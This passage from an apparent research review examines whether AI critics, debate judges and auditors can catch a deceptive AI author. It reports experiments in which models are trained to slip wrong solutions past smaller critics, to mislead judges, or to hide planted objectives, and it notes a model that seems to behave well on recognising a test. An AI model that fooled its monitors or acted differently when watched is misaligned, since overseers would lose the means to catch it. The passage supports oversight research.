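| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 27% | 0.03% |

A chain therefore helps only if critics have an advantage over authors of equal capability. Otherwise, each added step is mainly another chance to fail. Even with that advantage, the best chain in this example fails two times in three.

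Engels and colleagues estimate that, with the best number of steps, oversight of an author 400 points ahead would succeed from 9.8% of the time in their Wargames game to 51.4% in their Debate game. The blog version says success falls to nearly zero at a gap of around 1,000 points. These figures are extrapolations, since the models it lists differ by at most 274 points. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, but a deceptive model that passes one check becomes the overseer in the next and may let another deceptive model through.

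### An author that practises against a smaller critic

The models in those games were prompted to deceive. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead trained an author model to fool a particular critic. The paper is now mainly of historical interest because it used models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics, but it is still informative about the relative size of author and critic.

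A single model played both a "helpful" author, rewarded for correct and convincing solutions, and a "sneaky" author, rewarded for wrong and convincing ones. The critic, which in the main experiment was about a thousandth of the author's size, scored each solution. In each round, the researchers trained a new critic on solutions from earlier rounds, including the sneaky ones, and then trained the author against it.

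The author eventually fooled the critic in each round, but it needed more and more training to do so. Kirchner and colleagues confirmed this by attacking the critics with separately trained sneaky authors. After the initial round, a critic a hundredth of the author's size resisted all of these attacks for the 8,000 training steps allowed. A critic a thousandth of the author's size remained vulnerable to two of the three kinds of attack until the fourth round. A much smaller critic can become harder for a deceptive author to fool if it keeps learning from the author's earlier tricks. However, the researchers knew the right answer to every problem, so they could tell the critic during training which solutions were wrong, and nobody could do that for most long research plans.

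A critic the same size as the author did not become more robust in later rounds, while critics about sixty times smaller did. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out a poor choice of training settings as the cause, but they also suspected that a sneaky author can more easily simulate the mistakes of a critic that closely resembles it. This result is the most direct experimental evidence that a deceptive author benefits from being able to predict its critic, although it comes from one training method and one family of models.

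The author's only private information was that it was trying to deceive. The critic ranked solutions instead of accepting or rejecting them, so it had no false-alarm rate in the usual sense. To check the ranking, the researchers mixed equal numbers of right and wrong solutions and tested whether the one the critic scored highest was right. The top-scored solution was right more often in later rounds.

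The training also affected human judges, contractors who had 45 seconds to assess each solution. Over the rounds, they became better at judging the helpful author's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky author's. The decline comes from a pilot study with design flaws, but it suggests that an author that learns to fool an AI critic may also learn to fool the engineer.

Because the helpful author had to write solutions that a small critic could check, it solved fewer problems than a model trained only to be correct, whose solutions people struggled to follow. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids this loss of accuracy by having one model solve the problem and another translate the solution into a form that the critic can check. Its main theorem shows that the game's equilibria are exactly the translators that are both faithful and checkable. Faithfulness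 would be essential against a deceptive author, because a translator that tidied up the argument might remove the only sign of a planted flaw.

### Two copies of one small model

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SPC*, came closer to the strictest kind of equal capability. They started with two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and trained one as a "sneaky generator" and the other as a critic. The researchers gave the generator a correct step from a solution to a mathematics problem, and it rewrote the step to contain an error. The critic then read the solution up to that point and judged the altered step. The winner gained a point and the loser lost one.

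To confirm that an alteration was an error, the researchers had another model finish the solution many times. They used the altered step only if the model reached the right answer at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one.

| Author | Critic | How often the author fooled the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Before the games | Before the games | 20.6% |
| After round 1 | Before the games | 32.5% |
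| After round 1 | After round 1 | 13.2% |
| After round 2 | Before the games | 30.3% |

One round of training made the author better at fooling the original critic, but the critic improved more, and the contest became too one-sided to be useful. When Chen and colleagues trained the critic further on games between the two improved models, its accuracy on one benchmark fell from 76.8% to 72.0%. Training it instead on games between the improved author and the original critic raised its accuracy to 77.7%. Developers who train a critic this way therefore have a reason to keep the two sides evenly matched.

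The critic's false alarms make its first-round success less impressive. Chen and colleagues also tested it on steps from ordinary solutions that people had marked as correct or wrong.

| Critic | Wrong steps it caught | Correct steps it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Before the games | 74.2% | 32.2% |
| After round 1 | 86.1% | 40.6% |
| After round 2 | 76.9% | 25.2% |

After the first round, the critic objected more often to correct and incorrect steps alike, so some of the fall in the author's success from 32.5% to 13.2% may not reflect better recognition of errors. The second round did improve the critic, which caught slightly more errors than the original and raised fewer false alarms. But a critic that flags a quarter of correct steps would flag at least one step in about 95% of correct ten-step solutions, if its mistakes were independent.

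Chen and colleagues' contest is also easier for the critic than reviewing four thousand lines of code. The researchers chose the step at random, so the author couldn't look for the best place to hide an error, and the critic always examined that step. Apart from the original step and what it had changed, the author knew little that the critic didn't. An error had to make the solution fail every time, whereas a backdoor in payment code might do nothing until a particular transaction arrives.

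These results seem to conflict with Kirchner and colleagues' finding that a critic of equal size did not become more robust. One likely reason is that Kirchner and colleagues kept training their author until its wrong solutions were as convincing as right ones, while Chen and colleagues' author learned from a fixed set of completed games, over two rounds, and had less opportunity to search for the critic's weaknesses. Chen and colleagues' critic also wrote an analysis before giving its verdict, which may be harder to exploit than a single score. These two experiments don't show which difference matters more.

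### Debates before a weaker judge

In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments, debate helped judges that lacked information more than judges that lacked skill. Later tests have varied both the judge's strength and how much it can check.

In one 2026 experiment, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions about invented countries, such as whether a blockade had strengthened one side's economy. One copy argued for the right answer and the other for a plausible wrong one. Both could read a description of the country. The judge could not, but it could ask another model whether the description supported particular statements. The judge was either the same model as the debaters or the much smaller Llama 3 8B. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

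| Questions the judge could ask | Judge as capable as the debaters | Weaker judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

A little checking made both judges worse. The stronger judge's new mistakes came mostly from misleading answers. For instance, it asked whether a country had paid a fine "without dispute". The country had paid, but the description didn't mention whether anyone had disputed the fine. The model answering the question said "no", which damaged the honest debater's case. The weaker judge more often checked a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, and then trusted that debater. An engineer with time to verify only two of the author's claims about its payment code could make the same mistake, particularly if the author has filled its description with harmless facts that are easy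 to confirm.

The perfect score with 20 questions is weak evidence that thorough checking solves the problem, because it covers only 39 debates, compared with 318 for each of the other figures. A judge with a true error rate of 5.3% would have about a one in eight chance of making no mistakes in 39 debates. Surprisingly, a judge that knew nothing about the countries was right 98% of the time. An AI wrote both the right and the wrong answers, so the right ones may have been easier to recognise than a real deception would be. The dishonest debater had no private knowledge and hadn't trained against the judge. Every debate had one honest and one dishonest side, so the experiment couldn't measure how often the judge would reject sound work that had no dishonest opponent.

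A second experiment in 2026 tested a less hostile form of debate on logic, mathematics and programming problems. A strong model proposed a solution, and a critic running on the same model could agree or disagree. A weaker model from the same family then judged whether the solution was right. For comparison, the judge also assessed solutions without a critic.

Adding the critic raised the judge's accuracy by about 11 percentage points on logic puzzles with both pairs of models tested. It also produced clear gains with two of three pairs on mathematics (2.5 and 5.0 points) and with one of three on programming (7.6 points). The judges improved mostly by rejecting more wrong solutions, without rejecting more right ones. Further rounds of rebuttal added nothing, so most of the benefit came from the critic's first objection.

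The researchers originally reported macro-F1, which averages one F1 score for solutions that are right and another for those that are wrong. A reader objected that this measure rewards judges for giving balanced verdicts. If half the solutions are right, a judge that approves half of them at random scores 0.50, while one that approves 90% at random scores about 0.40, although both are right half the time. Judges given only the proposer's argument tend to approve too often, so the measure could make debate look better than it is. The researchers responded by reporting the accuracy figures above and a measure on which every judge that guesses at random scores zero. Debate's advantage remained in five of the eight combinations of models and subjects.

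The same reader raised an objection that matters more for deception. A critic that can agree with the proposer is more like an assistant marking homework than an opponent. The proposers were also trying to be right, so their mistakes were honest, and no one had trained either side to win. The judges did much worse when the critic was wrong. Those problems may have been harder, but the researchers suspect the judges often accepted the critic's verdict without checking it. If so, an equally capable critic that greatly helps a weaker judge when honest can mislead the judge just as easily when it shares the author's aims.

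### Audits of models with a planted objective

A critic can also investigate the author instead of a single piece of its work. Researchers test such audits by training a model to have a hidden objective, so they know what the auditor should find. This objective is private knowledge because the model's ordinary work need not reveal it. *AuditBench* (2026) evaluates auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviours.

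Success probably depends a good deal on what access the critic has to the model. When Wang and colleagues questioned a model about its hidden goal, it usually didn't reveal it, even after honesty training, whereas Anthropic's researchers found signs of a similar goal by reading a model's activations. The two results measure different things, and both teams knew which objective to look for. An auditor without this knowledge might also name a plausible objective for a model that has no hidden one. A fair test would therefore include several models without hidden objectives and not tell the auditor which they are.

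An auditor's advantage over a critic that reads only finished work is that it can put the author in any situation. AI auditors already do this; one gave Claude Opus 4.5 false search results. But the author may behave well only because it recognises the test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have done in some runs of the blackmail scenario. An auditor that could only watch the model's behaviour would have seen nothing wrong in those runs.
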